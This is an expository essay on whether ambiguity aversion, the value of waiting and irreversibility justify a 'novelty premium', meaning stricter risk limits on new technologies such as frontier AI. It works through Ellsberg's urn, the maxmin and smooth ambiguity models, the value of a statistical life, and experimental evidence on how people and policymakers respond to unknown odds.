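# Ambiguity, the value of waiting and irreversibility as reasons for stricter risk limits on new technologies and frontier AI

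## What a novelty premium is and what would justify one

A novelty premium is the extra strictness that a regulator applies to a new hazard compared with an established one that has the same mean estimated risk and the same stakes. An agency applies one if it tolerates an old solvent that kills an estimated one in a million of its users each year but rejects a new solvent with the same estimate, uses and price. Decision theorists have offered several reasons for applying a novelty premium, which rest on quite different assumptions.

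American safety law has long regulated new hazards more strictly than old ones. The lawyer and engineer Peter Huber (1983), in *Exorcists vs. Gatekeepers in Risk Regulation*, described two procedures behind the difference. Under "standard setting", which Congress mostly kept for old risks such as cars and coal, a firm can operate until an agency finds a danger and orders a change. Under "screening", the usual treatment of new pesticides, food additives and nuclear plants, the firm needs permission first and has to show that its product is acceptably safe. A screening agency can refuse a licence simply because it does not know enough. By contrast, the Supreme Court ruled in 1980 that the US workplace safety agency had to show a "significant risk" before tightening its limit on benzene. Screening also makes the firm pay for testing, so a company that expects to earn $19 million from a harmless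 pesticide will not spend $20 million to test it.

Huber's cases show that the law treats new hazards more strictly than old ones, but Huber did not match the hazards by estimated risk, so the cases do not show a novelty premium in the strict sense. *Regulation of Health, Safety, and Environmental Risks* (Viscusi 2006) comes closer with a comparison of 267 synthetic and 98 natural chemicals, of which about half in each group caused no cancer. The US Food and Drug Administration regulated 47% of the synthetic chemicals and 34% of the natural ones, although the synthetic group was less carcinogenic. Viscusi attributes this to a dislike of poorly understood risks, but it could as easily come from a dislike of the artificial, or from the Delaney Clause, a statute that banned artificial additives found to cause cancer however small the risk. "Synthetic" is also only a rough stand-in for "new".

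### Risk limits, expected value and unknown probabilities

Risk tolerance is the greatest risk that a regulator or firm will accept, and some industries express it as a number. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) cites the US aviation rule that failures preventing safe flight and landing should occur no more than once in a billion flight-hours. In the British nuclear industry, a risk of death above 1 in 10,000 per plant-year is unacceptable and one below 1 in a million is broadly acceptable. For risks between such bounds, safety engineers commonly apply the ALARP principle, which requires the operator to reduce the risk until it is "as low as reasonably practicable".

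Developers of frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose systems, mostly set no numerical limit on risk. They instead use capability thresholds, which are levels of performance that trigger extra safeguards. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) faults one developer for ruling out "severe harm" without defining it, and recommends that the developer state the most risk it will accept, ideally as a probability and a severity. Until a developer does so, nobody can tell whether its limit is stricter or looser than the limit on a reactor, or how large any novelty premium is.

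Setting a numerical limit requires weighing harm against benefit. The standard method is to calculate expected value by multiplying the value of each possible outcome by its probability and adding up the results. Where the harm is death, economists use the value of a statistical life, which is the amount people will pay for small reductions in the risk of death, scaled up to one expected death prevented. In Viscusi's illustration, a person who will pay $700 to remove a 1-in-10,000 chance of dying values a statistical life at $700 ÷ (1/10,000), or $7 million. The US Department of Transportation uses $14.2 million for analyses with a base year of 2025. At that value, a rule that cuts the yearly risk of death by 1 in 100,000 for a million people prevents ten expected deaths a year and is worth up to $142 million a year.

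These sums take the probability as given, but often nobody knows it. A regulator may think that a chemical kills either one user in a million or one in a thousand, and have no way yet to tell which. Uncertainty about the probabilities themselves is called ambiguity, as opposed to risk with known probabilities. The mean estimate is the average of all the probabilities of harm thought possible, weighted by their plausibility. Two hazards can have the same mean estimate even if one estimate rests on decades of accident records and the other on a guess.

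Viscusi, Huber and Bell (2019), in *Responsible Precautions for Uncertain Environmental Risks*, compare two gambles for the same prize. In the first, the chance of winning is exactly 0.5. In the second, 0.5 is only the player's best estimate, and the true chance could be higher or lower. They argue that the player should be indifferent between the two if the gamble is played only once. Many experiments have found that people prefer the known chance, even when it is somewhat below 0.5.

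New hazards are often ambiguous, but not always, and old hazards can be ambiguous too. Peter Huber doubted that ignorance explained the division between old and new risks in American law, because regulators lack good information about hazards as old as asbestos and wood fires. The failure rate of a new machine made of well-tested parts may be better known than the risks of either.

### The consistency default

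By default, two technologies with the same mean risk estimate and the same stakes should have the same risk limit. The stakes are what an accident would destroy, what the technology yields, and what it costs to make it safer. A novelty premium departs from this default by setting a stricter limit for the newer technology, and anyone who proposes one should give a reason for it.

The default follows from an expected-loss calculation. Suppose an accident causes a loss *L*, and the regulator gives weight *w*₁ to the accident probability being *p*₁, weight *w*₂ to it being *p*₂, and so on, with the weights adding up to one. The expected loss is *w*₁*p*₁*L* + *w*₂*p*₂*L* + …, which equals the mean probability times *L*. The regulator can therefore use the mean and ignore the spread of the possible probabilities, provided that *L* is the same whichever probability is true, the decision is made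 once and for all, and the regulator has no separate dislike of the spread.

Viscusi also makes an efficiency argument. People who understand their risks, and who can choose from a continuous range of options, will trade money for safety at the same rate in every part of life, including their choice of job, car and neighbourhood. A regulator who uses different rates saves fewer lives than the same money could. Suppose an agency spends $40 million for each expected death it prevents from a new hazard, while measures that would prevent deaths from an old hazard at $5 million each go unfunded. Moving $40 million from the new hazard to the old one would lose one life and save eight. Real disparities can be much larger. For a sample of 99 American hazardous-waste sites, a study by Viscusi, Joel Huber and Bell gives a cost of $10.9 billion per case of cancer prevented, about a thousand times the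 value they place on preventing one. Hazardous waste is not a new danger, so this figure shows how expensive inconsistency can be, whatever its cause.

Most new products replace old ones, as Huber pointed out, so banning a new product can leave an older risk in place. The Food and Drug Administration once banned bottles made of acrylonitrile, a plastic that leached small amounts of a carcinogen into the drink. It had no legal power to compare that risk with the risk from glass bottles. Exploding glass bottles had caused tens of thousands of injuries a year before plastic arrived. European transport regulators require this kind of comparison through a principle known by the French acronym GAMAB, under which a new system may bring no more risk than the existing state of the art. This is close to the consistency default, but it leaves open how to compare a known risk with an ambiguous one.

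Agencies have used estimates both above and below the mean. In its older risk assessments, the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) often used a high-end value for each quantity, such as the concentration of a chemical, the rate at which people swallow it and the length of exposure. If three independent quantities are each set at their 95th percentile, the chance that all three are really that high is 0.05 × 0.05 × 0.05, or 1 in 8,000. An agency that treats the result as its estimate applies extra strictness to whatever it understands least, and this is hard to see because the strictness is in the estimate rather than the limit.

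More recently, the EPA has cited uncertainty as a reason to leave out harm. Feldscher (2026) reports in *EPA will no longer consider health-related monetary benefits of reducing air pollution* that in January 2026 the agency stopped putting a money value on the health gains from air pollution limits, while still counting the costs to industry. The EPA said earlier figures for fine particles and ozone had given the public "a false sense of precision", as quoted in Resources for the Future's *How the US Environmental Protection Agency Got It Wrong About Monetizing Benefits*. Doubt about a number therefore does not by itself make policy more cautious, because its effect depends on the decision rule.

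### What resembles a premium

Some strictness towards new technology is consistent with the default, because thin evidence can raise the mean estimate itself. If a regulator starts by treating every accident rate from 0 to 100% as equally plausible, the mean estimate after *n* periods without an accident is 1/(*n* + 2). A machine with 98 accident-free periods then has a mean estimate of 1%, and a machine with 8 has one of 10%, so stricter treatment of the newer machine reflects its higher estimated risk. That starting assumption is far too pessimistic for most technologies, and a regulator with good reasons to expect safety would start with a lower estimate. But when the record is short, the estimate still depends mostly on the starting assumption, and almost every record is short when the probabilities are very small. To be 95% confident from experience alone that a failure rate is below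 one in a billion hours, an engineer needs about three billion hours without a failure.

Part of the safety margin in the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI corrects a mean estimate of risk that would otherwise be too low. According to Ziosi and colleagues, the margin has to allow for tests that miss some of what a model can do, for improvements in capability after the assessment, and for users who get round the safeguards. All of these make the true risk higher than the measured risk. Only a margin beyond the correction for them would be a novelty premium.

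Larger stakes are a separate consideration from novelty. A policy with an even chance of preventing 10 or 100 cancers prevents 55 on average, but a regulator may value it differently from one that prevents 55 for certain, for instance because many deaths at once damage a society more than the same number scattered. Viscusi accepts this and distinguishes it from inflating probabilities. The adjustment changes how heavily the harm from an accident is weighed, and it applies to an old dam as much as to a new reactor. The expense of control is also separate from novelty. Congress, in Huber's account, believed that keeping out a new risk was cheaper than cleaning up an old one. If that were true, cost alone would justify a stricter limit on the new risk. Huber thought it false, because keeping a product out can mean losing large benefits. American regulators often licensed uniquely effective drugs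 years after other countries had approved them, and patients went untreated in the meantime.

People are also simply attached to the familiar. In experiments, consumers pay modest sums to make a product safer, but many refuse to buy it at all if its risk rises slightly above what they are used to. Drinking-water surveys by Viscusi and colleagues suggest how strongly people can react to an unfamiliar threat. The researchers told Americans that tests had found traces of prescription drugs in tap water and that scientists did not know whether the traces were harmful. The 4,462 respondents who considered this risk would pay an average of $157 a year to eliminate it. At $10 million per statistical life, that sum would make sense for a hazard that kills about 5,100 Americans a year, roughly as many as die from injuries at work. In 2011, after the surveys, a World Health Organization review found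 no compelling case for extra water treatment.

The conversion makes overreaction look larger, because a household's payment protects several people and may be meant to prevent illness as well as death. The survey also cannot distinguish an exaggerated probability from a dislike of ambiguity. The share willing to pay $100 to $200 was four to six percentage points lower in the later interviews, after more press coverage, which suggests that novelty played a part. But those interviews began in December 2008, during a deep recession, which may explain part of the drop.

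### A two-period example

Suppose a technology yields 1 unit of benefit in each of two periods, and an accident does 80 units of harm. An accident in the first period does not prevent use in the second, and a unit counts the same in either period. If a unit were $1 billion, an accident would be as bad as about 5,600 deaths, using the Department of Transportation's figure for the value of a statistical life.

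The established version has a 1% chance of an accident in each period. The new version's chance is equally likely to be 0% or 2%, and it is the same in both periods.

| Version | Accident chance per period | Net value per period | Net value over two periods |
|---|---|---|---|
| Established | 1% | 1 − 0.8 = 0.2 | 0.4 |
| New, if safe | 0% | 1 | 2 |
| New, if dangerous | 2% | 1 − 1.6 = −0.6 | −1.2 |
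| New, on average | 1% | 0.2 | 0.4 |

Expected value alone does not justify a premium here. Both versions are worth 0.4, so by that measure the regulator should allow both. It would also set the same limit for each, at the break-even accident chance of 1.25%, because 0.0125 × 80 = 1. A premium would lower the limit for the new version. If the regulator allowed established technologies at up to 1.25% but held new ones to a mean estimate of 0.9%, the premium would be 0.35 percentage points. The new version would then be refused at 1%, while the established version would be allowed at the same estimate.

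Three considerations could justify that gap. First, a regulator may be averse to ambiguity and prefer the known 1% to the unknown one, but this justifies the gap only if such a preference should count in public decisions. Second, waiting may reveal whether the new version is the safe or the dangerous kind. The gain from learning before deciding, called quasi-option value, supports delay if the information arrives without anyone using the technology and soon enough to outweigh the benefits lost by waiting. Third, adoption may be irreversible, but the regulator then has to show that going ahead is harder to undo than holding back.

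## How ambiguity aversion tightens a limit, and by how much

Ambiguity aversion is the preference for a known probability over an unknown one with the same mean estimate. Economists have turned this preference into exact decision rules, which can be used to calculate how much stricter it makes the limit on a new technology. Whether a regulator should have the preference is a separate question.

### Ellsberg's urn

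The best-known evidence that people dislike ambiguity is a choice problem that the economist Daniel Ellsberg published in 1961. In *Ambiguity, learning opportunities and risk-neutral regulation*, Randall describes an urn that holds 30 red balls and 60 balls that are black or yellow, in unknown proportions. Before drawing a ball, a player chooses between a bet on red and a bet on black. The player then puts the ball back and chooses between a bet on "black or yellow" and a bet on "red or yellow". Each winning bet pays $100.

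| | Bet with a known chance | Bet with an unknown chance |
|---|---|---|
| First choice | Red: 1/3 | Black: between 0 and 2/3 |
| Second choice | Black or yellow: 2/3 | Red or yellow: between 1/3 and 1 |

Most people take the known chance both times, but no single probability *b* of drawing black fits both choices. A player who prefers red to black must think that *b* is less than 1/3. The chance of "red or yellow" is 1 − *b*, so a player who prefers "black or yellow" must think that 1 − *b* is less than 2/3, and so that *b* is more than 1/3. Attitudes to risk cannot explain the conflict, because every bet pays either $100 or nothing.

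The second choice is the first with a prize for yellow added to both bets. Under the statistician Leonard Savage's "sure-thing principle", something that two options share should not affect the choice between them, so anyone who prefers red to black should also prefer "red or yellow" to "black or yellow". Most people switch, because adding yellow changes which bet has the known chance.

### The maxmin rule

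In 1989 the economists Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler proposed a rule that fits these choices. Under the maxmin rule, the decision maker lists all the probabilities it considers possible, works out the expected value of an option under each, and judges the option by the lowest result:

V(*f*) = min E_π[*u*(*f*)], taking the minimum over every π in Π

Here *f* is an option, such as a bet or a technology, and *u*(*f*) is the value of its outcomes to the decision maker. Π is the set of probability distributions considered possible, and π is any one of them. E_π is the average outcome if π is the true distribution. The decision maker picks the option with the highest V, which maximises the minimum.

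In Ellsberg's urn, a bet on black is worthless in the worst case, when there are no black balls, while a bet on red is worth a third of $100 whatever the urn contains. A bet on "red or yellow" has a 1/3 chance of winning in the worst case, when there are no yellow balls, while "black or yellow" always has a 2/3 chance. A maxmin player, who picks the bet with the best worst case, therefore makes the usual choices of red over black and "black or yellow" over "red or yellow".

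In the two-period example, a technology with accident chance *p* is worth 1 − 80*p* per period, and refusing it is worth 0. A maxmin regulator values the new version at its least favourable probability, 2%, which makes it worth −0.6 per period, so the regulator refuses it. The established version has only one possible probability and is worth 0.2, so the maxmin rule produces a novelty premium.

The rule also implies a limit on the mean estimate. A maxmin regulator will allow the new technology only if the highest possible accident chance is at most 1.25%, the break-even point. If the possible chances run from zero to twice the mean, the mean can be no more than 0.625%, half the limit for an established technology. If the highest possible chance is ten times the mean, the limit on the mean falls to 0.125%.

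The rule's weakness is that it ignores how plausible each probability is. Suppose the regulator becomes 99% confident that the new version's accident chance is 0%, but still cannot exclude 2%. The mean estimate falls to 0.02% and the expected value rises to 0.984 per period, almost the full benefit. A maxmin regulator would still value the technology at −0.6 and refuse it. The decision depends entirely on which probabilities the regulator lists, and a cautious regulator could refuse almost anything by adding a high enough accident probability. In *Scientific Ambiguity and Climate Policy*, Millner, Dietz and Heal (2013) similarly object that methods based on maxmin assume the most extreme aversion to ambiguity and cannot use scientific evidence about likelihoods.

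### The smooth ambiguity model

Peter Klibanoff, Massimo Marinacci and Sujoy Mukerji published a less extreme alternative in 2005. Their decision maker might have a best guess of 20% for some outcome, but knows that the guess rests on "softer" information than an observed frequency of 20%, and so takes more care. In their smooth ambiguity model, an option *a* has the value

V(*a*) = *w*₁φ(EU₁) + *w*₂φ(EU₂) + …

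EU₁ is the expected value of the option if the first possible probability is the true one, and *w*₁ is the plausibility of that probability. EU₂ and *w*₂ are the same quantities for the second, and so on. The function φ (phi) represents the regulator's attitude to ambiguity. If φ is a straight line, the regulator cares only about the mean estimate, as in an ordinary expected-value calculation. If φ rises ever more slowly, a loss in a bad case counts for more than an equal gain in a good case, so the regulator is averse to ambiguity.

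A common choice is the exponential function φ(*x*) = −e^(−α*x*)/α, where α (alpha) is the curvature. A higher α means a stronger aversion. To get back to ordinary units, the regulator asks what certain payoff would be as good as the ambiguous technology:

value = −(1/α) × ln(*w*₁e^(−αEU₁) + *w*₂e^(−αEU₂))

For the new version, EU₁ is 1 and EU₂ is −0.6, with equal weights. At a curvature of 1, the two exponential terms are e^(−1) = 0.368 and e^(0.6) = 1.822. Their average is 1.095, whose logarithm is 0.091, so the technology is worth about −0.09 and the regulator refuses it. At a curvature of 0.5, the terms are 0.607 and 1.350 and their average is 0.978, so the technology is worth about +0.04 and the regulator allows it. The regulator switches from allowing the technology to refusing it at a curvature of about 0.65.

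The same formula gives the highest mean estimate that the regulator will tolerate when the accident chance is equally likely to be zero or twice the mean:

| Curvature | Value of the new version per period | Highest mean tolerated | Novelty premium, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (expected value) | 0.20 | 1.25% | 0 |
| 0.1 | 0.17 | 1.19% | 0.06 |
| 0.5 | 0.04 | 1.04% | 0.21 |
| 1 | −0.09 | 0.93% | 0.32 |
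| 10 | −0.53 | 0.67% | 0.58 |
| Maxmin rule | −0.60 | 0.625% | 0.625 |

In this example, ambiguity aversion can therefore justify any premium between zero and half the limit. A regulator would need a curvature of about 1.2 to justify holding new technologies to a mean of 0.9%. Evidence about the technology cannot show whether 1.2 is right, because curvature describes the regulator's attitude, not the hazard. Economists estimate such attitudes from experiments. Millner and colleagues cite a plausible range of 5 to 10, but that range is for an index that measures aversion in relation to total utility, so it cannot be applied to the table.

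The length of the commitment also matters. If the regulator must approve both periods together, the new version yields either 2 or −1.2 in total. The gap between the good case and the bad one doubles because the same unknown accident chance applies in both periods. At a curvature of 0.5, the two-period commitment is worth about −0.18, so a regulator that would approve one period would refuse to approve two.

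### What people would pay for safety

The smooth model can show how much more people at risk would pay for safety if they disliked ambiguity, although it does not determine the size of the premium. In *The value of a statistical life under ambiguity aversion*, Treich (2010) found that they would pay more under a plausible condition, but probably not much more.

The analysis starts from the standard formula for the value of a statistical life, which Courbage and Rey (2016) set out in *Value of Statistical Life and Changes in Ambiguity*. In simplified notation it is

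VSL = (*A* − *D*) / [(1 − *p*)*A*′ + *pD*′]

The baseline risk, *p*, is the person's chance of dying in the current period. *A* is the utility of their wealth if they survive, and *D* is the utility of leaving it to others if they die. *A*′ and *D*′ are the corresponding marginal utilities of wealth, meaning the extra utility from one more dollar. The numerator is the utility the person loses by dying, and the denominator is the expected utility of one more dollar.

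Most people would value an extra dollar more if they lived than if they died, so *A*′ is greater than *D*′. The denominator therefore shrinks as the baseline risk rises, which raises the value of a statistical life. The economists John Pratt and Richard Zeckhauser named this the "dead anyway" effect. Someone who will probably die soon has little reason to save money, so they may as well spend it on a better chance of survival. If money were worthless after death, a person with a 50% chance of dying would pay twice as much for each small reduction in risk as an equally rich person with almost no chance of dying.

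If the baseline risk could be either high or low, an ambiguity-averse person gives extra weight to the high figure and behaves as if the risk were higher than its mean estimate. The dead-anyway effect then raises what they will pay to reduce the risk. If the marginal utility of wealth were instead higher after the person's death, perhaps because a family would lose its only income, the effect would reverse, and ambiguity aversion would lower the value of a statistical life.

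Treich's numerical example suggested that the increase was too small to justify the large "ambiguity premium" that environmental policy appears to contain. An earlier version of the paper, *The Value of a Statistical Life under Ambiguity Aversion* (2008), described the likely effect on benefit-cost analysis as modest.

The dead-anyway effect is strong only when death is likely, and the risks that agencies regulate are usually small. In slides for a talk, *What is the Social Value of Preventing a Fatality?*, Treich (2009) gives the example of a mortality risk that is either 50 or 150 in 100,000. Even a person who considered only the worse figure would act as if the baseline risk had risen from 0.1% to 0.15%. By the formula above, that raises the value of a statistical life by no more than 0.05%, or about $1,250 on a value of $2.5 million.

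This calculation assumes that a safety measure removes the same amount of risk whichever figure is true. Many measures remove more when the danger is greater. Halving the risk in Treich's example would save 25 lives per 100,000 people if the lower figure is true and 75 if the higher one is. A person who considered only the worst case would value the measure at 75 lives instead of the mean estimate of 50, and would pay about 50% more for it. People less averse to ambiguity would pay a smaller premium. In such cases, ambiguity aversion cannot multiply what people would pay by much more than the ratio of the worst possible risk to the mean, which is 1.5 here and 2 in the two-period example.

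Environmental rules have often cost far more than these ratios could explain. The slides give estimates, in 1990 dollars, of $100,000 per death avoided for American seat-belt standards, $110.7 million for a ban on asbestos and $653 million for a limit on one chemical in drinking water. The median cost of saving a year of life was $19,000 in health care and $7.6 million in environmental policy. These programmes differ in many ways besides ambiguity, so the figures do not directly measure an ambiguity premium. But if ambiguity aversion were the main reason for the gap, it would have to raise the amount spent to save a year of life several hundredfold, and the smooth model does not support an increase that large.

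Ambiguity aversion may not make people protect themselves more. Treich found that it lowers the marginal cost of self-protection, because people who behave as if death were more likely place less value on the money they give up. Ambiguity aversion may also lower the marginal benefit, so the overall effect is unclear.

### Comparing two ambiguous hazards

Treich compared an ambiguous risk with a perfectly known one, but a regulator comparing a new technology with an old one usually faces two ambiguous risks, one more ambiguous than the other. *The Value of a Statistical Life Under Changes in Ambiguity* (Bleichrodt, Courbage and Rey, 2018) showed that in this case ambiguity aversion alone does not guarantee that people will pay more to reduce the more ambiguous risk.

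Their counterexample compares two hazards with the same mean risk of death, for example 50%. The true risk of the less ambiguous hazard is either 30% or 70%, and the two are equally plausible. The more ambiguous hazard keeps the 70% case but replaces the 30% case with a risk of 40%, with a plausibility of three in eight, and a risk of zero, with a plausibility of one in eight. A mildly ambiguity-averse person has a higher value of a statistical life when facing the more ambiguous hazard, as expected, but a person whose aversion is strong enough has a lower one.

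The reversal happens because the extra ambiguity is all on the favourable side. Both hazards have the same worst case, 70%. A strongly averse person pays almost no attention to the chance that the risk is zero, but does pay attention to the 40% case, which is worse than the 30% case it replaces. The person therefore shifts some weight from the 70% case to the 40% case, and acts as if the baseline risk were lower.

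Bleichrodt and colleagues explain the result through "ambiguity prudence", a preference for having ambiguity where the risk of death is low rather than where it is already high. They prove that more ambiguity always raises the value of a statistical life if the person is ambiguity prudent but not too strongly so. With the exponential function, the curvature itself measures prudence, so increasing the aversion also increases the prudence that can undo its effect. The example involves much greater risks than a regulator would normally consider, and it shows only that a reversal is possible. Still, because a reversal is possible, we cannot infer from greater ambiguity that a limit should be stricter without some knowledge of which probabilities are in doubt.

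A more practical problem is that people sometimes seek ambiguity, as Ellsberg noted. Later experiments found this most often with unlikely events and with losses, and a fatal accident is usually both. The urn bets offer a gain, with a known chance of at least a third, so they may be a poor guide to people's attitudes to a rare disaster. In the 2017 draft of their paper, Bleichrodt and colleagues proved that adding ambiguity to a known risk lowers the value of a statistical life for people who seek ambiguity. A regulator that simply followed these people's preferences would apply a looser limit to the new technology.

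### Why catastrophic stakes change the size

Millner and colleagues reached a very different conclusion about the size of the effect when they applied the smooth model to climate change. They started from 20 published estimates of climate sensitivity, the eventual warming from doubling atmospheric carbon dioxide. Each estimate is a probability distribution, and the 20 disagree, especially about the chance of extreme warming. They had no objective way to choose between the estimates, so they weighted them equally.

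They then used DICE, an established model of the economy and the climate, to compare business as usual with a policy that limits carbon dioxide to twice its pre-industrial level. They expressed the policy's benefit as an equivalent permanent increase in each person's consumption, and calculated it under two assumptions about damage from warming. Under both, 2.5°C of warming costs 1.7% of global output. At 5°C, the loss is 6.5% under the standard DICE assumption and 25% under a steeper one proposed by the economist Martin Weitzman.

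Under the steep damage assumption, with future wellbeing discounted at 0.1% a year, ambiguity aversion more than doubled the value of cutting emissions. The policy was worth about 20% of consumption to a decision maker who was neutral towards ambiguity and about 45% to one with an ambiguity aversion of 10, the top of the plausible range. Under the standard damage assumption, ambiguity aversion made almost no difference.

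The probabilities were the same in both calculations, so the difference comes from the assumed damage. If extreme warming does only moderate damage, it hardly matters which of the 20 distributions is right. With steep damage, the distributions that make extreme warming more likely imply a much poorer world. Losses also hurt more when people are poorer, which widens the gap between the distributions further. Ambiguity aversion puts extra weight on the distributions with the worst results, and at very high levels of aversion only the worst one matters, as under maxmin.

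The two-period example shows the same effect. At low curvature, ambiguity lowers the value by roughly half the curvature multiplied by the variance of the possible values. The new version's possible values, 1 and −0.6, each lie 0.8 from their mean, so the variance is 0.64. At a curvature of 0.5, ambiguity therefore lowers the value by about 0.16, from 0.2 to 0.04. If the technology were ten times as large, with a benefit of 10 and a potential harm of 800, its expected value would be ten times as great, but the variance would be a hundred times as great. A regulator with a curvature of 1 would tolerate a mean accident chance of 0.93% for the original technology and only 0.67% for the large one. For a technology a tenth of the original size, it would tolerate 1.19%, which is almost the same as the limit for an established technology.

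This dependence on absolute size follows from the exponential function. Millner and colleagues used a different function, under which ambiguity matters when the possible losses are large relative to everything society has. Under either function, the modest premium in Treich's work is compatible with the large one for climate change, because the stakes differ. A risk of 150 in 100,000 rather than 50 adds a one-in-a-thousand chance of death for one person, while severe rather than mild climate sensitivity could cost the world a large share of its future income.

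The climate result depends heavily on the steep damage assumption, and Millner and colleagues acknowledge that data give almost no support to any particular estimate of damage at high temperatures. A regulator that wants a large premium for a possible catastrophe therefore has to defend its estimate of the harm as well as its aversion to ambiguity.

Ambiguity aversion also does not always favour the more restrictive policy. In a 2010 version of the paper, Millner and colleagues noted that it can increase or reduce efforts to cut emissions, depending on the model's details. In general it favours whichever policy brings the outcomes in the good and bad cases closer together. Suppose the climate is either sensitive to emissions or not. Cutting emissions costs the same in both cases but helps only in the bad one, so it narrows the gap. Refusing the new technology in the two-period example closes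 the gap, because the example assumes that refusal is worth zero whichever accident chance is true. If the harm from refusing were also ambiguous, the same aversion could shrink the premium or reverse it.

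## Whether a regulator should be averse to ambiguity

The maxmin rule and the smooth ambiguity model show how large a novelty premium follows from a given aversion to ambiguity, but they offer no reason to have the aversion. The usual reason is democratic: the public dislikes ambiguity, so public limits should reflect the dislike. Written out, the argument needs four premises:

1. People dislike ambiguity about the kinds of harm that regulators deal with.
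2. The dislike is reasonable, and people would keep it after thinking it through.
3. A regulator should give weight to the reasonable preferences of the people it protects.
4. The state cannot make the ambiguity harmless by spreading it over many decisions.

If all four hold, a regulator should set a stricter limit on an ambiguous hazard than on a known one with the same mean estimate.

### How people respond to unknown odds

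For *Communication of Ambiguous Risk Information*, Viscusi, Magat and Huber (1991) recruited 646 people at a shopping mall in Greensboro, North Carolina, and asked them to imagine having to move to one of two areas. In Area A, two studies disagreed about how often pollution caused a nerve disease. In Area B, the risk was known, and a computer varied it until the respondent found the two areas equally bad. Every pair of nerve-disease studies had a midpoint of 175 cases per million, so anyone who averaged the two would answer 175.

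When the studies gave 150 and 200, the mean answer was 178. The researchers then widened the gap to 110 and 240, and the order of the studies mattered more than the ambiguity.

| Studies, in the order shown | Second study described as later? | Respondents | Median answer | Mean answer | Gave the second study's figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 110, then 240 | No | 58 | 180 | 191 | 13 |
| 240, then 110 | No | 29 | 175 | 170 | 4 |
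| 110, then 240 | Yes | 94 | 185 | 197 | 23 |
| 240, then 110 | Yes | 74 | 175 | 159 | 18 |

Averaged over the two orders, the answers were about 181 without dates and 178 with them, or 2 to 3% above the midpoint. The groups were too small to clearly distinguish this excess from zero. A maxmin respondent would have answered 240 every time. Almost a quarter of the respondents gave the second study's figure, whether it was the worse or the better. They may have believed that the second study was more accurate, which is different from disliking ambiguity.

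Respondents showed some sign of fearing the worst case. In a separate test on lymph cancer, they heard that the studies averaged 130 cases per million. When the studies ranged from 105 to 135, the mean answer was 130. When they ranged from 125 to 155, the mean answer was significantly higher.

Experiments with money can vary the odds and the stakes more cleanly. In *Ambiguity Aversion is the Exception* (published in 2017 as *Ambiguity aversion is not universal*), Kocher, Lahno and Trautmann tested more than 500 people with gains, losses and mixtures of the two, at different likelihoods. People showed the usual aversion for moderately likely gains, as in Ellsberg's urn, but with losses or lower likelihoods most were neutral towards ambiguity or sought it out. Among the minority who were not neutral, however, aversion reappeared for unlikely losses. This favours the case for a premium, because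 unlikely losses resemble a rare accident more closely than any of the other bets.

Unclear odds also do not seem to make people contribute more to a common safeguard. In *The Effect of Ambiguity in Strategic Environments*, Cabrales, Brañas and colleagues had 1,500 people representative of the Spanish population play a game in which a group succeeds only if its members contribute enough in total. A maxmin model predicted larger contributions when the odds and the effort required were ambiguous, but the average effect was zero.

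The officials who set limits may be more averse to ambiguity than the public. *Are Policymakers Ambiguity Averse?*, by Berger and Bosetti, studied choices between urns of red and black balls at the 2015 Paris climate conference. The participants included negotiators, researchers, journalists and business representatives from 52 countries, according to Todesco's *Policy Makers React to Ambiguity Like Other Humans Do*. The summary *Berger and Bosetti (2020) on Ambiguity Attitudes of Policymakers* (2022) reports a sample of 80 policymakers and a follow-up laboratory experiment with 189 students.

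The policymakers were generally averse to ambiguity. Berger and Bosetti also measured attitudes to compound risk, in which the odds are known but come in stages, as when a coin toss selects one of two urns with known contents. People may dislike compound risk only because they have trouble combining the odds. Participants' quantitative skills affected their attitude to compound risk but not to ambiguity, so poor arithmetic does not explain their aversion to ambiguity. Berger and Bosetti concluded that this aversion need not be irrational, whereas Todesco, in an article published by their university, describes the same people as not acting rationally.

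### Whether the dislike is reasonable

Gilboa, Postlewaite and Schmeidler (2009), in *Is It Always Rational to Satisfy Savage's Axioms?*, argue that it can be irrational to act on a precise probability that nothing supports. They imagine a talk titled "Cydophines and Abordites" and ask a listener who has never heard either word for the probability that all cydophines are abordites. Treating "yes" and "no" as equally likely gives 50%. But cydophines might be a subset of abordites, abordites might be a subset of cydophines, the two classes might partly overlap, or they might be separate. Treating these four cases as equally likely gives 25%. Savage's axioms permit either number, because they require only that a person's choices be consistent with each other. They even permit someone to be certain that smoking is harmless and to ignore all evidence to the contrary.

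In the two-period example, a regulator using expected value should allow the new version if it gives the 2% accident chance a weight below 62.5%, and refuse it if the weight is higher, because 0.625 × 2% is the break-even chance of 1.25%. The weight is set at 50% in the example, but if a real regulator had no evidence about the weight, its choice of a number would in effect determine whether it allowed the new version.

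Gilboa and colleagues apply the argument to a health official who must decide whether to add a vaccine to the standard set for newborns. The vaccine prevents deaths from a virus but also causes some deaths, and nobody knows the probability of dying from either. They think the official should not invent probabilities and act on them. The official could instead follow a default, such as common medical practice, or use a worst-case rule such as maxmin. They concede that a default can entrench the status quo and that maxmin violates the sure-thing principle, and they conclude that some decisions have no perfectly rational answer.

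This is a good argument for admitting ignorance, but it does not show that the newer option should be treated more strictly. Suppose the virus kills between 1 and 10 babies in 100,000, and the vaccine prevents all those deaths but kills between 0 and 5. The worst case is 10 deaths without the vaccine and 5 with it, so a maxmin official adopts the vaccine, while an official who follows the default does not.

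The best-known attack on ambiguity aversion is Al-Najjar and Weinstein's *The ambiguity aversion literature* (2009). They borrow a test from Gilboa and Schmeidler, under which a choice is rational if the person would not regret it after hearing an analysis of the decision that adds no new facts. They argue that ambiguity-averse choices fail this test when a person makes several decisions in sequence. An earlier draft, *The Subjective Approach to Ambiguity* (2008), works through examples based on Ellsberg's urn.

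The urn holds 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow. Before a draw, a maxmin player prefers a bet on "black or yellow", whose chance of winning is known, to a bet on "red or yellow", whose chance is unknown. Now suppose the player chooses only after hearing whether the ball is yellow. If it is, both bets win. If it is not, the chance of red is between 1/3 and 1 and the chance of black is between 0 and 2/3, so the player picks red. This amounts to choosing "red or yellow", the bet the player ranked lower before the draw.

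A player who foresees this reversal may pay not to hear about the ball. The statistician I. J. Good proved in 1967 that someone who maximises expected value never has reason to pay to avoid free evidence, because looking at it before deciding is, on average, at least as good as not looking. Joseph Kadane, Mark Schervish and Teddy Seidenfeld showed in "Is Ignorance Bliss?" (2008) that this result can fail for people who work with a set of probabilities instead of one.

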